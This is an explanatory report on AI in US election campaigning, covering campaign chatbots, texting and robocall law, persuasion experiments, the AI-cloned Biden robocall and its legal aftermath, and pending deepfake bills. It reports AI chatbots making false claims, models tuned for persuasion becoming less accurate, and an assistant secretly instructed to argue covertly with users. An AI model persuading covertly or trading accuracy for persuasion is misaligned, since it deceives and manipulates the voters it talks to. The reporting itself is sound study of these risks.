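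A candidate's chatbot can also make mistakes. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which sells organising tools to progressives, worries that a chatbot could give false information or that people could coax it into saying something horrific. Opponents could use a screenshot of that against the candidate. Wasim Khaled, whose company Blackbird.AI sells protection against such attacks, made a similar point about Ashley in 2023, arguing that developers can't foresee every question a hostile caller might ask.

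Carroll responds that Convos differs from ChatGPT and Gemini because it relies only on material from the client. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since a chatbot that can answer any question in any language has to compose new sentences. It can summarise an approved document badly, or guess when the document doesn't cover a question. Civox defended Ashley by pointing out that it had tested the software far more on politics than on snacks. The company also recorded why the software gave each answer so that developers could trace mistakes, but this doesn't correct what voters have already heard.

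When an outside group runs the chatbot, the candidate may have no say in its answers. In response to the Wisconsin texts, Taylor's campaign said it couldn't control outside groups and urged voters to examine the candidates for themselves. Dietram Scheufele, who studies emerging technologies and communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called the practice a "slippery slope". He argued that spreading misinformation was always possible, but doing it on this scale and almost in real time used to be very difficult.

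Storing these conversations also creates a privacy risk. A voter who tells a chatbot about an illness, a debt or their view of abortion gives the campaign more revealing information than a voting record, along with a phone number that identifies them. Mike Nellis, who runs the progressive agency Authentic, raised this concern about Ashley in 2023 and said he didn't know how secure the data was. Civox replied that it protected voter information to the standards of the campaign and technology industries, and that it wanted regulators to set stronger guidelines. It would not disclose what data had trained its models, or whether any came from companies that forbid political campaigning. Many Democratic operatives still worried about privacy in 2026, according to Axios.

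### Consent and identification rules

The main federal law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. It requires a person's consent before anyone calls their mobile phone with an artificial or recorded voice, or calls or texts it with an autodialer. The voice rule always applies to AI callers like Ashley. Texts need consent under the act only if the sender uses an autodialer.

The law defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers with a random or sequential number generator, and dial them. The FCC once read this broadly enough to include many mass-texting systems. In 2016 it advised that texts required consent unless a person sent them manually, according to its *In the Matter of P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020). Campaigns therefore turned to "peer-to-peer" texting, in which a volunteer or staff member presses send for each message.

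The Supreme Court narrowed the definition of an autodialer in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). According to Alliance for Justice's *Robocalling Rules* (2025), a legal guide for nonprofits, the amount of human involvement no longer matters, and software that texts people from an existing list is usually not an autodialer. Some plaintiffs have argued that it is one if it picks names from the list at random. When the guide was published, every federal appeals court to consider that argument had rejected it, including in a 2024 case against a county Democratic committee in Pennsylvania. A campaign can therefore usually send a voter an AI-written text without consent, but it needs consent to call the same phone with an AI voice.

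| Type of contact | Consent in advance | What FCC rules require the message to state |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written text to a mobile phone | Only if the sender uses an autodialer | No statement of who sent it, unless other rules apply |
| AI voice call to a mobile phone | Always | The caller's identity at the start, and a phone number |
| AI voice call to a home landline | Not for up to three calls in 30 days | The caller's identity at the start, and a phone number |

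The identification rule requires callers to say who they are, but not that the voice is artificial. The FCC also advises campaigns to stop texting anyone who replies "STOP", and requires them to stop if the texts need consent. Convos says its system honours such requests and can recognise them when voters use other words. After a voter opts out, the FCC's rules don't require the campaign to delete what it has already stored.

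Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call or text, or $1,500 if the sender broke the law knowingly, and a campaign is generally liable for what its vendor does. At $500 each, 1.1 million unlawful texts would cost $550 million. This risk is a good reason to keep having a person press send on the opening text, even if federal law no longer requires it. Some states also have stricter rules that ban automated texts in most circumstances.

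No federal law requires a campaign to tell voters that a chatbot is writing the texts. State deepfake laws rarely cover these texts, because they deal with fake images, video and voices. NPR reported that campaigns in California and North Dakota must disclose the use of a virtual assistant in their first message, and that New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule for election information produced with generative AI. Parsi's campaign was in West Virginia, where these states' rules don't apply.

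## Experiments with chatbots that argue for a candidate

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned voters in a real campaign to receive AI texts or no texts. Estimates of how well AI canvassing works therefore start with experiments on online survey participants. CBS News reported in October 2026 that early research suggested AI campaign texts could work. Two of the largest studies were published in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. Both measured the persuasion effect, which is the change in support for a candidate or policy that a message causes.

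### Six minutes with the other side's chatbot

Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election for their *Nature* study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) and named the policy issue or personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The chatbots were instructed to be polite and rely on facts. After three rounds of messages, which took about six minutes, people rated the candidates again. They knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*.

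People who talked with a chatbot that backed their own candidate barely changed their views. People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved roughly two to four points toward that candidate, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Most shifts of that size don't change a vote, since a person whose support for Trump falls from 95 to 92 points still prefers him. The researchers therefore also asked how people would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among people who had talked with the pro-Trump one.

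Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that one in 25 American participants switched to the chatbot's candidate. This figure is higher than the net change, perhaps because it excludes people who already supported the candidate.

The effects were much larger when Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections in 2025. People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points toward that candidate, and about one person in ten switched. The team suggests that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts fits this explanation. Few people there had firm views on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the chatbots moved support by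 10 points or more.

Many midterm candidates are closer to the ballot measure than to Trump in how well voters know them. But candidates also have party labels, which many voters treat as decisive, and the party leaders in the Canadian experiment were already familiar to Canadians. One of the journal's referees wondered whether AI persuasion works differently in countries with two main parties than in countries with several.

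The researchers surveyed the American participants again 41 days after the conversations and found that about 34% of the original effect remained, or roughly one point on the 100-point scale. They told participants the purpose of the study before election day to avoid influencing the election result, so the study has no evidence on how anyone voted.

Myers and Rosenbluth reported that the conversations were roughly four times as persuasive as television ads from recent presidential elections. Lin and colleagues, in their replies to the referees, described the American effects as "not that much larger" than those of traditional ads. Both descriptions can be fair because ads have so little effect. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimated that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. They had refereed the *Nature* study, and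 their commentary appeared alongside it.

### Why more persuasive chatbots were less accurate

To find out why the conversations worked, Lin and colleagues told some of the Canadian and Polish chatbots not to use facts or evidence. These chatbots were significantly less persuasive, and in one trial the effect fell by about half. Telling a Polish chatbot not to tailor its arguments to the individual made no significant difference, and neither did removing all instructions on how to persuade. The results contradict a common theory that people dismiss facts that don't suit their politics.

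*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested this on a much larger scale. In the study, 76,977 people in Britain talked with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models' size, instructions and training, then compared how far people's opinions moved.

Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 percentage points, according to Vargiu and Nai. Instructions mattered more. Telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points, while telling it to present plenty of good facts and evidence moved them by almost 11. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little.

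The biggest gains came from post-training, which is further training of a model that already works. The researchers trained some models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people. For others, they used a second model, trained to predict how persuasive a reply would be, to choose among several possible replies. These methods made models up to 51% more persuasive. With every method combined, the team estimated an average shift of 16 points, and 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A campaign or vendor could therefore gain more from cheap changes to an ordinary model than from paying for the largest one.

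Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and found that the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. About 60% of the claims made by OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate when the prompt told it to concentrate on facts, compared with about 80% under other prompts. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. He thinks a chatbot that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones and starts using worse ones.

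Suppose a chatbot makes 10 claims, of which 80% are accurate. When told to use more facts, it makes 25 claims, of which 60% are accurate. The voter now hears 15 true claims instead of 8, but also 10 false ones instead of 2. The extra true claims might account for all of the added persuasion.

The *Nature* study supports Rand's view but can't prove it. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries but were no more persuasive than the others. The researchers didn't vary accuracy at random, so other differences between the conversations could hide an effect of accuracy on persuasion.

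The accuracy ratings also involve judgement. The AI fact-checker, Perplexity, marked down a claim that Harris had shown unwavering commitment on health care and immigration, because she had changed some of her positions. A politically balanced group of people also rated claims to check the software's ratings.

Scholars disagree about how much to worry. Lisa Argyle of Purdue University wrote in *Science* that persuasive and politically lopsided falsehoods threaten the legitimacy of democratic government. A *Nature* referee found the results mildly reassuring, since the chatbots were polite and fairly accurate compared with cable news or social media, and could inform people who pay little attention to politics. Lin and colleagues then dropped the phrase "grave threat to democracy" from their paper.

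Campaign vendors keep their chatbots to approved material, which should reduce false claims but also gives the chatbots fewer facts to use. The vendors' chatbots may therefore be less persuasive than the ones in these experiments, which could draw on anything the models had learned.

### Will voters talk without being paid?

Survey participants expect to finish a task and are usually paid for it, whereas a voter loses nothing by ignoring a campaign's text. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told Myers and Rosenbluth that outside experiments it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots." When a referee raised the same point, Lin and colleagues agreed and added that people who join survey panels and choose studies about AI may also be easier to persuade than other people.

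In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how many people would talk to a chatbot. They bought ads on Meta that invited people to chat with an AI and offered some of them $1 to do so. The paid offer reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The reply rate to the Wisconsin Supreme Court texts, which offered no money, was about the same.

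People who reply to a political text are probably more interested in politics than average. That is a disadvantage for the sender, because Lin and colleagues found smaller effects among people more involved in politics.

A field experiment from November 2026 gives the best measure of how the effects of a staged conversation differ from those of ordinary use. It concerned a policy, universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own AI assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, some had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The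 rest had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as an imaginary ballot measure. The open conversation changed the vote by 21 percentage points, while the covert arguments changed it by about one point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

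Most of this difference has two causes. Basic income seldom came up, even though the researchers chose it because it relates to jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert assistant had encountered it, so the team added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 40% had still never seen a mention. The assistant also said less about basic income when it did come up. The relevant sentences ran to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. After adjusting for people who never saw a mention, the team estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations.

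A campaign's chatbot argues openly, so the larger effect is a better guide to a long exchange with a willing voter. But many text exchanges are short, and a voter who asks one question and reads a two-sentence answer gets something closer to the 54 words. Campaigns also can't count on voters starting the conversation. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

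Several other trials from 2026 used people who had agreed to take part. The British experiments in *Science* did not compare chatbots with human persuaders, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in written conversations. If this holds for campaigns, a chatbot could replace a volunteer once a voter has replied, but the campaign would still have to get voters to reply.

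Hackenburg, Hewitt, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied what people did as well as what they thought. In experiments with 14,779 people, talking with a chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the size of the effect on people's opinions didn't predict the size of the effect on their actions, so a chatbot that makes voters like a candidate more may not win their votes. The petition result doesn't show whether chatbots can win votes either, because voting takes more effort than signing a petition and may come weeks after the conversation.

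Some campaigns hesitate to tell voters they are texting an AI, but in one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that said it was an AI was exactly as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Looking partisan, which a candidate's chatbot can hardly avoid, may do more harm to its persuasiveness than disclosing that it is an AI. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

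### From a million texts to changed votes

The following example estimates what an AI texting programme might achieve by sending one million texts, slightly fewer than the outside group in Wisconsin sent.

| Step | Rate | Basis for the rate | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who get a text | | | 1,000,000 |
| Voters who reply | 1% | Reported in Wisconsin | 10,000 |
| Voters who finish three rounds of messages | 50% | Assumed | 5,000 |
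| Voters who change their vote by the end | 2% | Measured in the US experiment, assumed to hold for texts | 100 |
| Voters whose change lasts about six weeks | 34% of those | Measured for ratings of the candidates, assumed to hold for votes | 34 |

The 50% is probably too high, since the vendor Vector Political reports far fewer long exchanges, though it counts exchanges of ten texts, which is a higher bar than three rounds. The 2% may be too low for a less famous candidate, or for the undecided voters whom the Wisconsin group tried to reach. At the 10% that the researchers found in Canada and Poland, 500 voters would change their minds and 170 would still hold the new view six weeks later.

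The effect of a conversation in the last week of a campaign has less time to wear off, so the true figure for well-timed texts might lie between the last two rows of the table. Few statewide races are close enough for any of these totals to matter. The reply rate limits the result more than anything else. If 5% of voters replied, every later figure in the table would be five times as large.

### The cost per persuaded voter

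Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for conventional advertising. The final version of their paper appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the range as $48 to $75. This is the best-known cost estimate for political chatbots, but it depends heavily on two assumptions.

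The team first tested chatbots against human messages in two experiments with about 10,400 people in total. In one, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case was about equally persuasive. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In the other experiment, a newer chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign ads on three issues.

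The researchers estimated the chatbot's cost per person persuaded by dividing the price of a conversation by the lasting effect, 5%. Their Meta ads, which offered participants no payment, produced 55 conversations at about $3.68 each, or about $74 per person persuaded. The $48 estimate is based on Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money, where a conversation cost about $2.39. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people.

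For advertising, they assumed that showing a video to one person costs 5 cents, and that an ad has only 1% as much effect in real life as in an experiment, where people have to watch. The resulting effect is 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

The comparison is lopsided, because the team reduced the effect of the ads by 99% but didn't reduce the effect of the chatbot. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's experimental effect would survive in the real world, and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer was 14%. If both the ads and the chatbot kept 14% of their effect, conventional ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot about $340 to $530.

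Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these assumptions to produce a conservative estimate for ads, and that the assumptions may overstate how well chatbots work. The choice is somewhat reasonable, since experts tend to overestimate persuasion and people who type replies are at least paying attention. But they also found that people recruited on Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those recruited through Meta.

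The cost estimate is also for changing opinions on policies, which are easier to change than a vote for president. If the same conversations changed 2% of votes and a third of those changes lasted, they would cost roughly $350 to $540 per lasting changed vote, even if they worked as well in the real world as in the experiments.

Texting avoids the cost of recruiting people through ads, but the campaign still pays for texts that nobody answers. In the example above, the 100 changed votes would cost less than $100 each only if the whole programme, including software and staff, cost less than one cent per text. For the 34 lasting votes, the limit would be about a third of a cent.

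### Ordinary texts that remind people to vote

Campaigns also text their own supporters to get them to vote, and the evidence on these texts comes from real elections. During the 2018 midterms, the political scientist Katherine Haenschen and colleagues worked with Vote.org, a nonprofit that encourages people to register and vote. They randomly assigned about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states to get a text or no text, then checked public voting records. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

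The wording and timing of the texts mattered. Texts that urged people to vote early didn't raise turnout, because the same number of people voted, only sooner. Haenschen said an effective text must mention election day and appeal to the social side of voting, for example by noting that voting records are public. Shaw, Dun and Heise also found that texts raised turnout in 2018, in their case among evangelical Christians in three competitive California congressional districts (*Mobilizing Peripheral Partisan Voters*).

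A turnout increase of 0.25 percentage points means 2,500 extra voters for every million texts, compared with 100 changed votes in the AI example. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because some of the extra voters will support the opponent. If 90% support the sender's candidate, the candidate gains 2,000 votes over the opponent. If only 60% do, the gain is 500. Each voter who switches from the opponent changes the margin by two votes, so 100 switched votes are worth 200. Even then, a simple reminder to likely supporters does better, and it doesn't require a reply.

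The 2018 result may not hold now that voters get so many more political texts, and a reminder from a nonprofit may be more welcome than one from a candidate. But the trial shows that testing texts on real voters is practical. Turnout is easy to measure because it is public record, but how people voted is secret, so a test of persuasion has to rely on a survey. No ordinary survey could detect a change of 100 votes in a million.

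A more practical test would start with the voters who reply. The campaign could randomly assign them to a chatbot that argues for the candidate or to one that discusses something else, then survey both groups before election day. Wisconsin's 10,000 replies would have been enough to start such a test, but probably too few to detect an effect of one or two points.

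## The fake Biden robocall and federal rules

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of January 23, 2024, thousands of people in the state got a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The voice said Republicans wanted Democrats and independents to vote in the Republican primary, and called this "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. It then urged listeners to stay at home on primary day, saying, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." The advice was wrong, because people who voted in the primary could vote again in November.

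### A script, a magician and a borrowed phone number

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who said he had worked on campaigns in 38 states, ordered the calls. He had a contract with Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the nomination, to get Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. Kramer said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls, and the campaign denied any involvement.

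The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined Kramer, reconstructs the scheme from emails, text messages and an interview with him. On Friday he asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to send a robocall on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. A little over an hour later the magician sent back two recordings made with voice software from ElevenLabs. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

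Kramer also falsified the caller ID, a practice called spoofing. Biden wasn't on the New Hampshire ballot, so a super PAC was encouraging Democrats to write in his name. Kramer looked up the group's FEC filings and used the phone number of its treasurer, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. He later explained that people are more likely to answer a local number. The recording told listeners to call that number if they wanted no more calls.

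Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls in about an hour on Sunday evening. Strangers soon began calling the former party chair, who spent the time until the primary correcting the message. Biden won as a write-in candidate, but nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the calls.

Kramer later testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI in politics, and called the stunt his "one good deed this year". Some evidence fits this. He told investigators he picked the former chair partly because of their media contacts, expecting them to make a fuss. But he also texted the magician "shhhhhhh" when the first news stories appeared, and the magician said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer may have wanted publicity for the calls without wanting anyone to know who had made them.

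### How investigators traced the calls

Kramer wrongly told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. Investigators can trace one without the caller ID by following it back one phone company at a time, because each company knows which company passed it the call.

The Industry Traceback Group, which traces calls for the phone industry, had identified Lingo Telecom by January 31 as the carrier that put many of the calls on the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, which in turn named Voice Broadcasting, a company with the same owners. By February 7, 17 days after the calls, investigators knew that Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer. The public learned his name more than two weeks later, when the magician spoke to NBC News, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days after that.

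### Four cases about one recording

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids sending false caller ID to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The agency started with $1,000 per call, doubled it because the conduct was deliberate and harmful, and multiplied that by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked. At the same rate, the fine for all 9,581 calls would have been about $19 million. One commissioner, Nathan Simington, dissented.

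Kramer violated the caller ID law by using a false number, and the FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence of his intent. If he had played the same recording from his own phone number, the FCC would have had to use a different law.

Kramer refused to pay the fine and may never have to. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that an FCC fine doesn't bind anyone until the Justice Department sues and wins a new trial, where the defendant can ask for a jury and the FCC's findings carry no weight. The fine accrues no interest in the meantime. The case concerned fines against large phone companies, but the FCC's order against Kramer relies on the same collection procedure. If the ruling applies to him in the same way, the department has until late September 2029 to sue.

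Such a lawsuit would be easier to win than the criminal case was, because Kramer has admitted choosing the number deliberately. The government would still have to prove that he meant to defraud or harm someone. The FCC counted the unwanted calls to the former party chair as harm, which gives the government an argument that doesn't depend on what voters believed.

The FCC proposed a $2 million fine over Lingo's handling of caller ID. In August 2024, Lingo settled, agreeing to pay $1 million, check its customers more thoroughly and follow strict procedures for authenticating caller ID. The FCC had more leverage over Lingo than over Kramer, a consultant who could ignore its letters, because a phone company can't survive for long if other carriers refuse its traffic. In February 2024, the FCC had announced that carriers could do this if Lingo didn't deal with illegal robocalls within 48 hours.

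Kramer was tried in a state court in June 2025. He faced 11 felony charges of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. The jury acquitted him of all of them. Ramer's Associated Press report, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, describes the defence. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's early place in the primary calendar, but the state voted early anyway. Kramer's lawyers argued that this made the vote a meaningless straw poll, which the voter suppression law didn't cover. They also argued that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in the state.

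Ramer thought the jurors apparently accepted the straw-poll argument, but juries don't give reasons for a not guilty verdict, and they may have believed Kramer's account of his motives instead. The straw-poll argument was weaker than it sounds, since the party later dropped its threat not to seat the state's delegates. But prosecutors had to prove each charge beyond reasonable doubt, under laws that depended on what kind of election this was and whether Biden was a candidate in it.

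Kramer lost a civil case five months later. The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters had sued him and the three companies. The companies settled. Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge ruled against him by default, without a trial. According to the League of Women Voters, the court found that he had violated the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and two state laws on political messages. The judge awarded each of the three voters $7,500 and banned Kramer from doing anything similar nationwide.

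The League calls this a critical precedent, but it is a modest one because nobody argued the other side and a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. The ban matters more, since a judge can punish anyone who defies an injunction. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Kramer told reporters that he had ignored the lawsuit because a jury had already acquitted him on 22 counts, and that he wouldn't pay. An acquittal doesn't prevent a civil lawsuit, which requires less proof.

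None of the four cases depended on a law written for deepfakes. Kramer's opponents did best with old laws that apply to anyone, regardless of how he made the recording.

### AI voices under robocall law

On February 8, 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI voices count as "artificial" under robocall law. Lawyers at Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that robocalls with AI voices are still legal if the caller follows the rules for other artificial or recorded voices. The agency's press release, however, announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal, and many headlines repeated this.

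The 1991 act already covered Kramer's calls without the ruling, because his message was a recording and the act restricted recorded calls, whoever or whatever supplied the voice. The ruling made more difference to interactive callers such as Shamaine Daniels's Ashley, which generate their sentences during the conversation. It also closed a possible loophole, since the restrictions apply even if a live agent is on the line controlling the artificial voice (Inside Global Tech, 2024).

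Kramer said that the rules would never have changed without him. The timing gives his claim some support, but the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, two months before the calls, according to Akin's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### The proposal to label broadcast ads

In July 2024 the FCC proposed a separate rule for political ads on television and radio, over Republican objections. Broadcasters, cable operators and satellite providers would have had to ask advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, announce this on air and record it in their public files on political advertising. The proposal covered ads about issues as well as candidates, and didn't ban any content.

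The proposed notice was almost the only protection stations could offer viewers against a deepfake in a candidate's ad, because stations can't censor those ads. But stations would have had to rely on advertisers to answer honestly, and a campaign willing to fake an opponent's confession might also be willing to lie to the station.

Another objection was that the rule would not have covered the internet, so the same ad could have carried a notice on a local station but not on YouTube. Sean Cooksey, the Republican who then chaired the FEC, also argued that the FCC was intruding on the FEC's authority.

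The proposal was still pending when the FCC fined Kramer that September, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The agency hadn't adopted it by the time Donald Trump won the presidency, and in January 2025 he made Brendan Carr, who had opposed it, the FCC's chairman. By the end of that year the agency had shown signs of loosening regulation, Insurance Journal reported. Federal rules still don't require a station to tell viewers that an ad contains AI content.

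### What the FEC's existing ban covers

In 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen asked the FEC to write a regulation on deceptive AI in campaign ads, confirming that a deepfake of an opponent could break the existing federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation. In September 2024 the FEC declined and instead issued an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency understands existing law. The commission concluded that the ban applies whatever technology the deceiver uses, whether a cloned voice or a forged letterhead.

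The ban has two parts. First, a federal candidate, or a candidate's employee or agent, may not fraudulently claim to speak or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them. Second, no one may pretend to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money, so a scammer who clones a senator's voice to collect donations breaks the law.

The first part doesn't cover most people who might make a deepfake, including ordinary voters and super PACs that act independently. It also applies only to federal races, so it doesn't cover candidates for governor or state legislature.

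Even a federal candidate may be able to use a deepfake of an opponent without breaking the law. Suppose a Senate candidate runs a television ad in which an AI copy of the opponent confesses to taking bribes, and the ad ends with the candidate's usual statement of approval. Viewers may believe the confession, but they know whose ad it is. Public Citizen argued that putting false words in an opponent's mouth amounts to speaking on the opponent's behalf. Under the other reading, the law only forbids lying about who is behind a message. The interpretive rule left this dispute to be decided case by case.

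Kramer's calls show how narrow the first part is. He clearly made a false claim to speak for a candidate when he imitated Biden and used a Biden supporter's phone number. But the first part would have applied only if he had been acting as Phillips's agent, and he said the calls were his own idea.

The FEC left the gap open partly because only Congress can close it. For years the commission has recommended, with support from both parties, that Congress extend the first part of the law to everyone and stop requiring that the misrepresentation be damaging. Enforcement has also been a problem, because the FEC needs four commissioners to act on a case and had fewer than four from May 2025 until at least the end of that year.

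### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered bans and labels for AI campaign material since 2023. In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee, then chaired by Amy Klobuchar, approved three bills: a ban on deceptive AI content, a labelling requirement and voluntary guidelines for election officials. Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024) warned that their future was uncertain because congressional leaders disagreed on how to regulate AI. None became law, and members have since proposed several more bills.

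| Bill | What it would do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban people from knowingly spreading realistic AI fakes of federal candidates to influence votes or raise money, and let the candidate sue | In a House committee in May 2026, with no vote scheduled |
| AI Ads Act | Ban fraudulent AI misrepresentation of candidates and committees, damaging or not | Reintroduced in July 2026 |
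| Securing Elections from AI Deception Act | Require labels on AI-generated campaign content across the country | Introduced in October 2026 |
| FAIR Elections Act | Restrict the use of AI to suppress votes, and protect voter rolls | Proposed in 2026 |

The first bill is the broadest ban on deepfakes of candidates. It would protect news coverage and satire, according to ModernAction's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*. Its main advantage is that the candidate in the video, who has the strongest reason to act, could go to court without waiting for the FEC, and a judge could order the fake taken down. But the New Hampshire calls were over in about an hour, so the threat of damages would have been a better deterrent than an order to stop.

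One objection to the bill is that it may violate the First Amendment, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The bill's defenders can argue that a knowing fake of a real person is closer to fraud or defamation than to a disputed claim about a voting record. Another objection is that a candidate with good lawyers could abuse the law by suing over an unflattering parody a week before the election, forcing its maker to spend that week in court.

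In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) criticise 31 states' approach to election deepfakes, but their argument applies equally to Congress. If a law defines AI narrowly, a dishonest campaign can tell the same lie with a different tool. If it defines AI broadly, it covers ordinary photo editing and even autocomplete. They would rather punish narrow kinds of deception, whatever the tool.

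They also think election officials now worry more about fake evidence of fraud than about fake ads. In California's June 2026 primary, people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting, according to Los Angeles County's registrar. A law about candidates' faces and voices wouldn't cover those videos.

The AI Ads Act comes closer to what Powers Gardner and Cleland want, because it builds on the law against fraudulent misrepresentation. Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, sponsor the bill. According to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026), it would write the FEC's recommendations into law, and Common Cause is among its supporters. Schiff argues that fraudulent AI ads are already common and will get harder to recognise. But the bill applies only to AI content, so it would not cover a campaign that misrepresents a rival with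 a hired impressionist.

Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, introduced the labelling bill on October 21, 2026, less than two weeks before the midterms and too late to affect them. An earlier version she proposed in June 2024 would also have banned using AI to deprive people of their vote by fraud, according to the Benton Institute's *Rep Shontel Brown Introduces Legislation to Protect Elections from AI Deception*. It covered state and local elections as well as federal ones, and put the Federal Trade Commission, which normally polices businesses, in charge of enforcement. It had 46 original cosponsors and the support of the NAACP.

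Label requirements are easier to defend in court than bans, but they apply to a lot of speech that deceives nobody. The people most likely to comply are also those who aren't trying to deceive anyone. NY1 (2024) reported that Republicans have opposed similar measures because they think the measures would give regulators too much power.

Brown's ban on defrauding voters has a stronger constitutional footing, since it concerns lies about voting itself. But it may add little, since the court in the League's lawsuit found that Kramer had already broken the Voting Rights Act. A specific law could still help prosecutors if it defined the offence clearly enough to rule out arguments about straw polls.

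Senators Jeff Merkley and Alex Padilla proposed the FAIR Elections Act, which deals with voter suppression more generally. Dan Vicuña of Common Cause, which supports the bill, worries about both AI that misleads voters and flawed data systems that wrongly remove eligible voters from the rolls (Senator Padilla's office's *Padilla, Merkley Seek New Election Safeguards Amid Growing Misuse of AI*). Addressing both problems may win the bill more support from voting-rights groups, but it also ties the AI provisions to a partisan fight over voter registration.

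A broader bill has got further. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would require online platforms to remove AI deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). It wasn't written for elections, but depending on its exceptions, a politician might be able to use it against a fake campaign video.

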